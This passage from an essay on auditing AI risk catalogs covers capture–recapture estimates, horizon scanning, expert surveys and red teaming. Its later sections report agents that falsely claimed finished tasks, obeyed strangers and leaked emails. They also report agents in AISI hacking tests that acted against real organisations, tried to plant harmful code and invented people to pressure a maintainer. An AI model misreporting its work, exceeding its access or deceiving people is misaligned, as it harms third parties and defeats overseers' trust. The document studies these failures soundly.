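The result also shows that this test can miss large gaps. Four of the ten categories never appeared as themes: operational and technical failures, information integrity, environmental impact and national security. If Jaworski and Sutton had left all four off their list, the test would not have detected the omission.

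Some of these absences could be due to chance. A random sample of 96 passages has a 38% chance of missing a theme that occurs in 1% of passages and a 5% chance of missing one that occurs in 3%. The chances of missing a theme were higher here because the passages came from only 30 reports by 15 companies.

Chance is a poor explanation for the absence of operational and technical failures, though. When the researchers sorted the whole collection into their fixed categories, 30.4% of the 2024 reports mentioned any AI risk and 18.3% mentioned these failures, or about three in five of the reports that discussed AI risk. Probably either the model described these failures in other terms or the researchers merged them into another theme. Jaworski and Sutton acknowledge that the sample doesn't validate the four absent categories.

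A larger sample would fix only part of this, because companies write annual reports for shareholders and regulators. In them, directors describe the dangers to the company that they recognize and are willing to put in writing. The language model tagged passages in only seven of the 9,821 reports as describing harm that AI had already caused, and when the researchers read those passages, they found a real incident in only four of the reports.

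Annual reports also leave out most of the companies that build the most advanced systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. It linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet, but OpenAI was not in the sample because it is private and makes no such filings. Reading more annual reports is unlikely to reveal that agents in a laboratory have begun leaving messages for one another. The method works on any text, so a tester who cares about such dangers could label accident investigations or the laboratories' own test reports instead.

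### Counting the cases that fit nowhere

If a catalog is complete, a person sorting real cases into it should seldom need a box marked "other". *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can predict the effects of policies, uses such a box. One part of the benchmark lists seven "pathways" by which a rule on AI can fail. For example, a developer may escape a rule by working in another country, or officials may see a violation but have no power to punish it.

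The researchers sorted 26 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, into pathways, with "other" as an option. Seven reports fitted a pathway and 19 did not, including a wrongful arrest, a self-driving vehicle crash and an error by a welfare algorithm.

A general risk catalog would fail a test in which 19 of 26 reports fit none of its categories. Le and colleagues took this result as a sign that the scheme works as intended, because its seven pathways describe failures of governance and most of the reports describe faulty products. Their reading is reasonable, but the count alone can't support it, because a case outside the catalog's scope and a case that reveals a missing category both end up under "other". To separate them, the tester should write down what the catalog is supposed to cover before sorting anything, and remove the cases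 that fall outside it. A tester who defines the scope afterwards can explain away any misfit.

The option to answer "other" made a large difference. The researchers had apparently sorted the same 26 reports earlier without it, and compared the results with pathways they had derived from each incident by fixed rules. In 20 cases, the rule-derived pathway was among the first two choices. So a scheme can seem to work fairly well on cases that mostly don't belong in it if "other" isn't an available answer.

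Four of the seven pathways, including the theft or escape of a dangerous capability and races between rival developers or states, had no cases. Le and colleagues think these are rare in the database because it mostly records harms from products already in use. A lack of cases is therefore no reason to delete a category, and such a database is a weak test of whether a catalog covers dangers inside laboratories.

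*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) makes the count routine by assigning each incident involving an AI agent to whichever of OWASP's agent categories it fits and marking the records that fit none. Someone still has to read the marked records and work out whether they have anything in common, as the MIT team did with the risks that didn't fit its starting framework.

So far, researchers have done this only on a small scale. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents when *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) appeared in April, so 26 reports are less than 2% of it. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), nobody has applied any incident taxonomy to the full database. The MIT team's AI Incident Tracker already labels records from that database with the Repository's categories, so the team could go further by publishing the number of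 records that fit none of them.

### Estimating what every list has missed

The capture–recapture method estimates how many risks are missing from every list. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

Now suppose two researchers separately write lists of AI risks. The first list has n1 entries, the second has n2, and m risks are on both. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first (m ÷ n2) should be close to the share of all risks that the first researcher found (n1 ÷ N, where N is the unknown total). Rearranging gives

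N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Suppose one researcher lists 30 risks and another lists 24, with 18 in common. Three quarters of the second list is also on the first, so the first list probably contains three quarters of all the risks. That would put the total at 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together the researchers have listed 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different risks, which would leave four that neither has found.

The formula assumes that the two researchers compile their lists independently. If the second researcher copies from the first, the lists share more entries and the estimate falls. If they divide the subject, with one studying accidents and the other crimes, the lists share few entries and the estimate is far too high.

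| How the lists arose | Entries in common | Different risks listed | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 18 | 36 | 40 | 4 |
| Second researcher copied from the first | 22 | 32 | About 33 | About 1 |
| Researchers covered different subjects | 9 | 45 | 80 | 35 |

The copied list is dangerous because the estimate suggests that the catalog is almost complete when it isn't. If there are really 40 risks, the two lists together miss eight instead of four. AI risk catalogs often borrow from one another, so this error is likely.

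*Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a corrected version by the statistician Chapman, which adds one to each count:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

For the independent lists, this gives 39.8 instead of 40. The correction is more useful when the lists share no entries, because the simple formula then divides by zero.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that compared two medical databases, lists conditions for using the method. The sources must be independent, use the same definition of a case and cover the same period and place. The population must not change, the chance of detection must be the same in all sources, and the researchers must recognise every case that appears twice.

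AI risk lists don't meet most of these conditions. Their definitions differ, they date from different years, and new risks appear in between. Some risks are also much easier to notice than others. Almost every general catalog includes discrimination, but few mention AI welfare. When both researchers find the obvious risks and miss the obscure ones, their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low.

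The estimate can change greatly depending on which entries are judged to match. If a stricter reader decides that five of the 18 shared entries are different risks, the overlap falls to 13, the estimated total rises from 40 to about 55, and the estimated number missing rises from four to about 14.

With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some of the copying. *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists*, a New Zealand study, estimated how many crashes were missing from every database, using models that account for links between the databases. These models still need an assumption about the missing crashes, because there are no data on them.

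### Entries that appear only once

Anne Chao, a statistician, devised an estimate in 1984 that uses how often each item turns up. If many risks are on only one list, there are probably many more on none. Let S be the number of different risks found, f1 the number that appear on exactly one list, and f2 the number that appear on exactly two. Then

N ≥ S + f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) gives an example in which six rounds of software testing by crowdworkers found 12 different bugs, seven of which turned up once and two twice. Chao's formula gives an estimated total of 12 + 7² ÷ (2 × 2), or about 24 bugs, so roughly half remain to be found. The paper's own estimator also gives 24.

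The result is a lower bound because it is about right if every bug is equally easy to catch and too low if some are well hidden. With few lists, statisticians also multiply the added term by (t − 1) ÷ t, where t is the number of lists. For the two independent lists above, 18 risks appear once and 18 twice, which gives an estimate of 40.5, close to the earlier 40.

Applying the formula to the 24 MIT subdomains would be misleading, because a risk that only one framework names would normally be counted under one of these broad categories. AI welfare is probably the rarest subdomain, and two frameworks mention it. If no subdomain appears in only one framework, f1 is zero and the formula estimates a total of 24, which makes the catalog look complete. A tester would have to go back to the separate entries, decide which describe the same risk, and count how many frameworks name each one.

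### Where people have used these estimates

Software engineers use capture–recapture to decide when to stop looking for defects. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and if most of the defects found were each found by only one inspector, many more probably remain. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) describes this use. The engineers don't need an exact total to make this decision.

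Medical researchers have used the method to estimate how many articles a literature review missed. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* reports an example by Rücker and colleagues, who applied two statistical models to each of two reviews. For a review on bile duct stents, one model estimated 82 missing articles and the other 127. For a review on sickle cell disease, the estimates were 140 and 188. Both models indicated that the reviews had missed many articles, but for each review the higher estimate exceeded the lower by a third or more.

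The MIT editors could have used the same method to estimate how many suitable frameworks their own search missed, though not how many risks. They would have needed to count the frameworks they found in more than one way, but their figures don't show this because they credit each of their first 43 frameworks to only one route (the database search, citations or experts).

Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI risk catalogs or AI incident databases, though the incident databases look like obvious candidates. In April 2026, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218. If every incident in the smaller collection were also in the larger one, the capture–recapture formula would give a total of 9,218, with none missing from the larger one. If only half were, the total would be about 18,400.

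Those two answers depend on matching incidents between the collections, which is difficult. The collections define an incident slightly differently, and it isn't clear when one AI incident ends and another begins, or whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or several. Both collections also rely heavily on news reports, so they are not independent, and a harm that journalists overlook is probably missing from both.

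The closest use in AI is in testing a single system. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) asked how long a developer should test a system before releasing it. They built on the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Under this estimate, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared only once. If a developer runs 1,000 test sessions and 12 of them show a failure seen in no other session, the next session has about a 1.2% chance of showing a new kind of failure.

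A developer who checks this figure after every session might stop when it happens to be low. The researchers therefore designed an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The developer chooses an acceptable risk and a level of confidence, and stops when the limit falls below that risk. The method gave tighter limits than simpler uses of Good–Turing on a set of real sessions with coding agents.

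Using test sessions works better than comparing catalogs because the sessions are something like a random sample, whereas people who write risk catalogs choose which risks to include and read one another's work. The basic method assumes that the test tasks resemble the work users will give the system, although the researchers also adapt it to cases where the two differ.

The limit is also a probability, so it doesn't measure how bad a new failure would be. If the remaining chance is one in 1,000, a system that handles a million sessions could still produce about 1,000 sessions with failures the developer never saw in testing. That rate may be acceptable for spelling mistakes, but not for break-ins at other companies.

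### Risks that no list-maker could have seen

Suppose ten more risks exist that neither researcher could have listed, because nobody has yet had a reason to imagine them. The lists still have 30 and 24 entries and share 18, so the estimated total stays at 40 when the true total is 50. Capture–recapture can only estimate how many risks the researchers could have listed but didn't. A risk with no chance of appearing on any list doesn't affect the overlap, and adding lists from other people who couldn't have thought of it doesn't help.

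The other tests have the same limit. NIST's experts could only include risk areas they knew about, and a language model that labels company reports can only label what the companies wrote. An incident database can only cover risks that have already led to an incident.

Tests can find some missing risks before they happen. For example, a tester could have used the anticipated risks in the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues to find omissions in another catalog. Testers who run a system as Li and Hays propose don't need to imagine a failure in advance, as long as they recognise it when it happens. But their estimate applies only to the system they tested and the tasks they gave it. If the developer adds a new ability, the old sessions contain no evidence about the failures that come with it.

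AI safety benchmarks also focus on familiar risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) classed 170 of the roughly 210 benchmarks it surveyed as tests of "known knowns", risks that people are aware of and understand. It warns that this emphasis can create unwarranted confidence.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends that people who estimate an AI system's risk leave an ample buffer for dangers they can't foresee. Engineers similarly build bridges to carry more than the expected load. They can use records of many earlier bridges to help choose the margin, but developers of a new kind of AI system have to rely much more on judgement.

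## What does horizon scanning find that catalogs lack?

Horizon scanning aims to catch risks before they appear in a list, a company report or an accident record, by asking people what they have noticed at the edges of their work. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on anticipating invasive species, defines it as a systematic search for weak signals, meaning early signs of developments that current research ignores or barely mentions. Conservationists ran their first global scan in 2009, have repeated it every year, and have checked what became of the first results.

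### From a hunch to a published list

The conservationists adapted the Delphi technique, in which experts give judgements over several rounds and can change them after seeing what others think. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, each of 20 participants first suggested at least two issues that they considered emerging, globally important and not widely known among conservationists. Most had asked other people for ideas, so at least 369 people contributed. *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation* lists where such ideas come from: conversations with colleagues, social media, news, blogs, podcasts, government reports and recent research papers.

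The 20 participants then received a description of about 200 words for each of 81 issues and scored every issue from 1 to 1,000. An issue scored near 1,000 only if few people knew about it and it was likely to have substantial effects on the environment. A well-known issue scored near 1 however serious it was, so AI-assisted cyberattacks would score low today.

The organisers converted each person's scores into ranks and averaged the ranks. An invented example with three experts shows why.

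| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average score | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 343 | 2.3 |
| Issue 2 | 400 | 60 | 50 | 170 | 1.3 |
| Issue 3 | 390 | 40 | 30 | 153 | 2.3 |

Expert A gives high scores to everything, so the average score puts issue 1 first although the other two experts rate it lowest. The average rank puts issue 2 first. Ranking keeps one generous scorer from deciding the result, but if Expert A is the only one who has seen issue 1 happen, it also discounts the group's best evidence.

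Discussion gives the group a chance to correct such mistakes. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a panel of 26 scored 96 issues, discussed the 35 highest-ranked at a workshop and chose 15 to publish. An issue that ranks 36th in the opening round normally gets no discussion, so a mistake in its score goes uncorrected. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* describes the same procedure with 27 participants, who scored anonymously and more than once. They could therefore form a private opinion, hear other people's reasons and revise their scores without defending the change in public.

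The organisers also have to decide how broad an issue may be. An entry such as "regulation of bioengineering" contains many smaller issues, so it typically scores higher than any one of them. A broad category in a coverage audit gains credit in the same way. Yet *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), a post by the conservation scan's organisers on The Applied Ecologist's Blog, reports that their most successful issues were often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Many people have already heard of the vague ones, and it is hard to know what to do about them. An organiser who accepts vague entries will probably end up with something like the headings of an existing catalog.

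The 2026 conservation list includes specific issues. One is that appetite-suppressing drugs could change land use, presumably because people who eat less need less farmland. Another is the unknown effects of mirror biomolecules, which are mirror images of the molecules found in nature. Someone with a catalog of threats to wildlife could file these under "farming" and "pollution" after hearing of them, but the headings alone would not have led them to either issue.

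### What became of the topics of 2009

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) traced each of the 15 topics from the first scan through the scientific literature and the news media.

| Outcome after ten years | Number of topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five most important topics include microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Eleven of the 15 topics (73%) had at least moderate effects. That is a good result for issues chosen because few people knew about them, but the sample is small. If we treat it as a random sample of what the method produces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 89%. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites a similar figure from medicine, where a review found that a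 long-term Delphi study had been accurate on 14 of 18 issues (78%).

The conservationists' figure may be a little high, because they checked their own work and measured importance partly by media attention, which publishing a list of 15 topics may have encouraged. A bigger problem is that the review covers only the topics the panel chose. It doesn't count the important developments the panel missed, and the abstract of *Ten Years On* mentions no follow-up of the suggestions the panel rejected. In the 2026 scan, the panel dropped 81 of 96 issues. If 73% of the dropped issues also turned out to matter, the scoring would have added nothing, and the people who made the suggestions would deserve the credit.

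A reviewer could follow up both groups to test whether experts can tell real signals from false ones or are merely good at collecting signals. This would take little work if the organisers kept their long list. The collecting is more useful to a catalog maker, who can check a list for gaps against all 96 suggestions, including those that the panel found too unlikely or too familiar.

### Looking ahead at AI

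Governments have also looked ahead at AI, using other methods. In October 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published the paper on future risks of frontier AI that the MIT editors added to the Repository 14 months later. It describes five scenarios for 2030, which differ in how capable AI systems are, who controls them and how safe they are. Officials can use such scenarios to check whether a policy would still work if the future differed from what they expect. Scenarios are less useful for finding unlisted risks, because they have to be plausible to a wide audience and so tend to combine developments that people already discuss.

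The OECD's expert group on AI futures published ten priority risks in November 2024, including more sophisticated cyberattacks, races between developers, the concentration of power, and governance that cannot keep up with the technology. Each of the ten has a close counterpart among the 24 MIT subdomains, so merging the two lists would not add a column to an audit. This is to be expected, because a group choosing priorities will tend to agree on risks that most of its members recognise, whereas an issue scores lower on the conservationists' scale if it is well known.

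Both exercises are too recent for a ten-year review, and nobody appears to have checked an AI exercise against later events as the conservationists did. The evidence that scanning works therefore comes from ecology and medicine. AI changes faster than ecosystems, which makes the signals harder to catch in time. But an AI scan could also be checked sooner, since two or three years might be enough to show which of its topics mattered.

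### Asking 272 experts about a fixed list

The survey by Saeri and colleagues looks like a horizon scan because it used the Delphi technique with a large panel. In three rounds from September to November 2025, experts gave ratings and reasons, saw everyone's anonymous answers and could then change their own. Of the 272 who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. For most questions, the experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

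Experts rated a risk's severity by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For example, an expert might put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". Each expert did this twice, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Dividing points let experts express uncertainty that a single rating would hide.

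The conservation panel starts without a preset list, while this panel started with the 24 MIT categories. The published methods describe no step at which an expert could propose a 25th. With three rounds, the researchers could have asked for missing risks in September and had the whole panel rate the suggestions in October and again in November.

Saeri and colleagues write in their design notes that they wanted to be confident that the list represented the full range of risks. They chose the MIT taxonomy as the most comprehensive available and describe it as designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, meaning that every risk fits exactly one category. But the categories for weapons and dangerous capabilities overlap, as the survey paper acknowledges in a footnote. Its limitations section also acknowledges that the chosen taxonomy may omit some outcomes and that not every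 catastrophic scenario fits the categories.

*Trouble on the horizon* says that researchers often misuse the term "horizon scanning". By its definition, a survey of priority issues catalogues ideas that people already have. The AI survey fits that description, and its organisers set out only to rank known risks, but readers may mistake its results for those of a search for new risks.

A risk that is missing from a survey's list can also be missing from its results. The researchers asked all the experts to pick the three categories that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first at 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Even if every expert had most feared a risk outside the list, that risk would have scored zero, just as if nobody had thought of it.

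An unlisted concern can also affect the score of a listed risk. In written comments, one expert cited recursive self-improvement as a reason for rating competitive dynamics as severe, and another mentioned it when rating AI systems that pursue their own goals. The concern may therefore have raised the scores of both categories, but readers can't tell by how much.

The comments contain several observations that a horizon scan might have picked up. One, under "false information", is that open-source software projects are struggling with bogus bug reports written by AI. Another is that many websites can't distinguish AI agents on people's phones from the phones' owners. The expert wrote this under "loss of consensus reality", although that category's definition is about personalised misinformation and filter bubbles.

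Saeri and colleagues chose which comments to print partly by whether they reflected a pattern across several experts. That is a fair way to summarise a debate, but a search for weak signals would need to favour comments that don't fit a pattern, because only one person may have noticed an early sign. The researchers have published their data, so someone could still search the comments for risks that fit none of the categories.

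Even a listed risk can drop out if a later stage of the study has no place for it. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but not harm to AI systems. The researchers told experts to rate AI welfare by adapting the column for human and civil rights, which many found difficult. The paper leaves AI welfare out of its main charts and warns readers not to take the low ratings to mean that AI welfare doesn't matter.

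There were good reasons to keep the list fixed. The experts already had to rate each risk under two scenarios and then judge seven kinds of actor and 14 industries, and the researchers decided against dividing the categories more finely because of the extra work. A risk proposed halfway through would also have had fewer ratings than the others. But a single open question would have taken each expert only a few minutes. It would have needed to come before the 24 categories, since people who have just read a list tend to think of things that resemble it.

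### Starting from the system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* proposes a search that begins with one particular AI system instead of a list or an expert's hunch. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers trace the chains of events that could end in disaster and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. The assessor describes the AI system under four headings:

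- Capabilities: what it can do, such as plan or write code.
- Domain knowledge: what it knows that could be dangerous, for instance about software weaknesses or biology.
- Affordances: what it can reach and use, including access that nobody intended to give it.
- Impact domains: the people, institutions and parts of nature that it could affect.

The assessor then takes one item at a time and asks what harm would become possible if that item rose to its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. The paper calls this bottleneck analysis. The assessor also considers whether the system could do harm by being good at something dangerous or by failing at something important, and next looks for combinations, such as weak judgement with strong hacking skills. For each hazard, the assessor writes out the steps from the system to the harm and estimates likelihood and severity in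 broad bands, because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be guesswork.

Anthropic's misconfigured security tests show how horizon scanning could find a risk that has no category. An assessor working on access would have asked what happens if the supposedly closed network is actually open. The model could then attack a real company with the same skills and instructions.

Asking about access uncovers this hazard because the question doesn't start from a kind of harm. The hazard looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, though, and the assessor must first have decided that the test environment is part of the system. Someone who defined the system as the product customers buy would never have asked about the test network.

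The work also grows quickly with the number of items. An assessor who divides a system into 20 items and considers success and failure for each has 40 questions to answer and 190 pairs of items to check for dangerous combinations. The framework therefore lets a small team stop at broad groups of items, which saves time but makes the team more likely to overlook a specific hazard.

Structured analysis also depends partly on catalogs. The framework's taxonomy comes with example hazards, and its designers tell assessors to add others that suit the system. They recommend four sources of ideas: lists from other fields, such as MITRE's catalog of hacking techniques; lists of AI hazards in areas such as finance and biosecurity; general collections, including the MIT Repository and incident databases; and new suggestions from experts, other stakeholders, or language models whose output a person has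 checked. An assessor who turns to the Repository for ideas will think first of the risks it already contains.

Borrowing from another field can still turn up new risks. The designers give the example of phishing, a standard entry in MITRE's catalog, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away access. When asked what an AI system would add, the assessor thinks of personalised messages written automatically for each victim. Specialists already know that risk well, but asking the same question about a technique that nobody has yet connected with AI could turn up a new one. Language models' suggestions need more caution, since those that La Malfa and colleagues collected were mostly familiar.

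The workbook for the analysis was an early test version when the paper appeared, so there is no record of it finding hazards before they happened. The method examines what a given system could do, so it would have little chance of predicting a change that comes from elsewhere, such as a new drug that alters the demand for farmland. A panel with varied interests is better able to notice that kind of change, though it is less able than an assessor with access to the system to notice an open network.

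### Who is on the panel, and who acts on the result

Three of the 15 conservation topics from 2009 had not emerged after ten years, and one had only low effects. That rate of false alarms would be tolerable in a catalog. If an auditor added 15 new columns to the MIT team's pilot audit, the language model would have about 14,000 more marks to give, roughly 60% more. Four of those columns might prove pointless, but the extra marking would take little compute. The greater burden would fall on readers, who would have 39 categories to think about, including some distractions.

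Anonymous scoring stops people from deferring to a famous colleague, but it doesn't help if shared assumptions lead the whole panel to overlook the same thing. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* acknowledges that its issues reflect the people who took part. Most of them came from developed economies, and too few came from industry, local communities and government. Critics of the Delphi technique say it can give unjustified confidence in subjective judgements, though the paper cites evidence that structured methods of this kind improve group judgement and have outperformed prediction markets.

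The AI survey drew 79% of its experts from Europe and North America. Among experts with a recorded employer, 45% worked at universities and nine people (4%) worked at companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The small number from these companies matters because their staff may see emerging risks before outsiders do. Some OpenAI staff had noticed their agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but even a panel of experts meeting in June 2026 could not have known about it without any of those staff.

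*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* compares panels with automated searches of online text. Software covers more material, but somebody has to choose the keywords. Experts can report things that are not yet online and notice problems that have no name. The MIT team's keyword search would miss both. But this advantage depends on who is on the panel, and employees of AI companies may not be free to describe what they see at work. The 2014 conservation scan collected suggestions from hundreds of people and had a panel of 20 score them. An AI scan could do the same with anonymous suggestions.

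A good list can still go unused. The scan's organisers publish in a scientific journal, and no organisation has a duty to respond. *Ten Years On* found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of and involved in most of the 2009 issues. This doesn't show that the scan was the reason, because microplastics, for example, would probably have attracted attention anyway.

An AI scan would face the same difficulty with catalogs. Somebody would have to recommend its results to the MIT editors, whose admission rules might exclude a list of 15 unrelated issues. Publication can also be slow. Saeri and colleagues finished collecting answers in November 2025 and published their full paper in June 2026, and a weak signal may grow stronger during a seven-month delay.

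Catalog makers could avoid most of this by running a scan themselves, because the people who heard about a new risk would then also decide whether it deserved a category. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the conservation scan has a budget of £9,000 a year and often spends less, although that presumably excludes the time its panel volunteers.

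## Can red teams find hazards that nobody has listed?

Expert panelists can report only what they have noticed, and assessors can examine only the hazards they think of. People who try out a system may also run into something that none of them expected. A red team is a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail or cause harm, and the term covers two practices.

Some red teams work from a list of known harms, such as instructions for making a weapon, and try to get a model to produce them. They may discover a new way of producing a harm, but the harm itself was already on the list. In open-ended red teaming, the testers have no fixed list. They use the system in many ways, write down whatever looks wrong, and decide afterwards what kind of harm it is.

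In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team explains that safety benchmarks measure harms people already recognise, so they are little help when a model gains a new ability. The team explores such abilities and helps define new categories of harm. For example, language models had become more persuasive, so the team considered how criminals might use them. However, the MIT catalog already listed persuasion among its dangerous capabilities when Microsoft published the paper in January 2025.

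### How much red teaming starts from a list

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. People did the testing in 38 of them, and software did it in the other 190, usually with one AI model writing attacks on another. Nearly all the automated methods start from fixed target queries, which are harmful requests that the tested model ought to refuse. Researchers keep the queries the same and change the method of attack, so they can credit any improvement to the method. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, but it can't reveal a harm that nobody put in the queries. About four in five of the 228 therefore worked from fixed targets, without counting the human exercises, not all of which were open-ended.

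Some automated methods take their targets from existing catalogs. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) generates test cases from the names of AIR 2024's 314 categories and so, like that catalog, has no categories for AI system safety. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a method for testing agents, builds its list of harms by combining earlier lists, including OWASP's.

Testers can also inherit a list without choosing one. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes practitioners who reused published collections of harmful questions, one of which sorts its questions into 14 categories. Others borrowed classifiers, programs that label an answer harmful or harmless, and so accepted someone else's definition of harm. These testers often believed that their data was diverse, but it varied only within the borrowed categories.

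*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 benchmarks and found a similar imbalance. It classed 33 as tests of risks that people anticipate but don't yet understand, and some of these tests use red teaming to search for new forms of a familiar harm. Only two benchmarks looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

Feffer and colleagues also tested how much the instructions matter. They took the instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave them to the same attacking model. The least detailed version might name only "physical harm", while the most detailed named a particular poison. Over 22,500 attacks, the broadest and the most specific instructions produced more harmful answers than those in between. Instructions with examples of harm did better than those without, and instructions that defined the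 harm did worse.

Vague instructions did not make the attacks less productive, which is mildly encouraging for open-ended testing. But the researchers counted how often the attacker produced the harm that the instructions named, so the experiment can't show whether vague instructions lead testers to unlisted harms. Feffer and colleagues conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery", because the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find.

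### Two weeks with six agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe an exercise in which the testers had no list of harms.

**Access.** The researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to email, chat and other software. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the researchers' own. It had an email account, access to a private chat server and long-term memory, and it could run commands and edit its own operating instructions. Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled its permissions. Agents with less access could not have done most of what later went wrong.

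The team first told the agents to email greetings to members of the laboratory. It then invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to "break" the agents in any way they liked. But the team was looking for faults that arise when a model has tools, a memory and authority to act for someone, so it set aside well-known faults of language models, such as made-up facts, unless these endangered people using the agents.

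The chat server recorded the conversations, the agents kept their own notes, and the team published the full chat logs. The researchers also compared the agents' accounts with what had happened. In one case, an outsider asked an agent to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. Anyone who read only the agent's notes would have thought it had completed the request.

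The team wrote up 11 cases in which agents failed and five in which they refused or coped, then looked for patterns across them. Agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They obeyed strangers, one of whom obtained records of 124 emails. One agent made larger and larger concessions to a person who kept complaining. In one case, an agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, took them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare.

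Replication was the weakest step. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures could happen, which takes only one example, so they didn't estimate how often the failures happen. Repeating a case would also be difficult because the agents changed during the study. When one researcher asked two agents to move a file, one complied and the other refused. The agents then discussed the request in a shared channel, and the one that had complied said it would refuse in future. A tester who repeated the request the next day would probably have got a different result. The team also upgraded OpenClaw partway through. A proper repeat would need fresh agents, the same software and many trials.

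The researchers propose calling what they saw "failures of social coherence", meaning that an agent doesn't keep a consistent picture of itself, the people it deals with, and who can see what it writes.

"Social coherence" is a useful name for engineers who want to find a common cause, but it would make a poor audit category because an auditor would struggle to decide whether a law addresses it. The leaked emails already belong under privacy, obedience to strangers under security, and bad practices that spread between agents under multi-agent risks. False reports of completed work would make a better category, because a legislator could require companies to keep records that don't depend on the agent's account. In the MIT catalog, such reports would probably go under "lack of capability or robustness", where any rule on reliability would make them look covered even if no law dealt with them.

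### The behaviour that AISI was not testing

Testers sometimes find a hazard while measuring something else. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did so in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff were measuring seven models' hacking skills with challenges on simulated networks. They had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and given the agents internet access so they could see the most the models could do.

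In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the challenge and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. One agent also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

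The test was not designed to detect any of this. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. The institute then reviewed all 122 runs, with software scanning the records and experts reading them. An evaluator who recorded only whether each agent solved its challenge would have missed the episode, so open-ended reading of the logs did more to reveal the hazard than the design of the test.

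The table shows misbehaviour in about a fifth of runs, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in such runs, because they were not independent. Some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

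AISI calls the behaviour new because deception that arises without any instruction to deceive had until recently been largely theoretical. But the catalogs already included deception and cooperation between agents. They lacked a category for tests that harm outsiders, an omission that the attack on Hugging Face had exposed earlier that month. The AISI runs are therefore better evidence that this hazard recurs than that red teams find hazards before anyone else.

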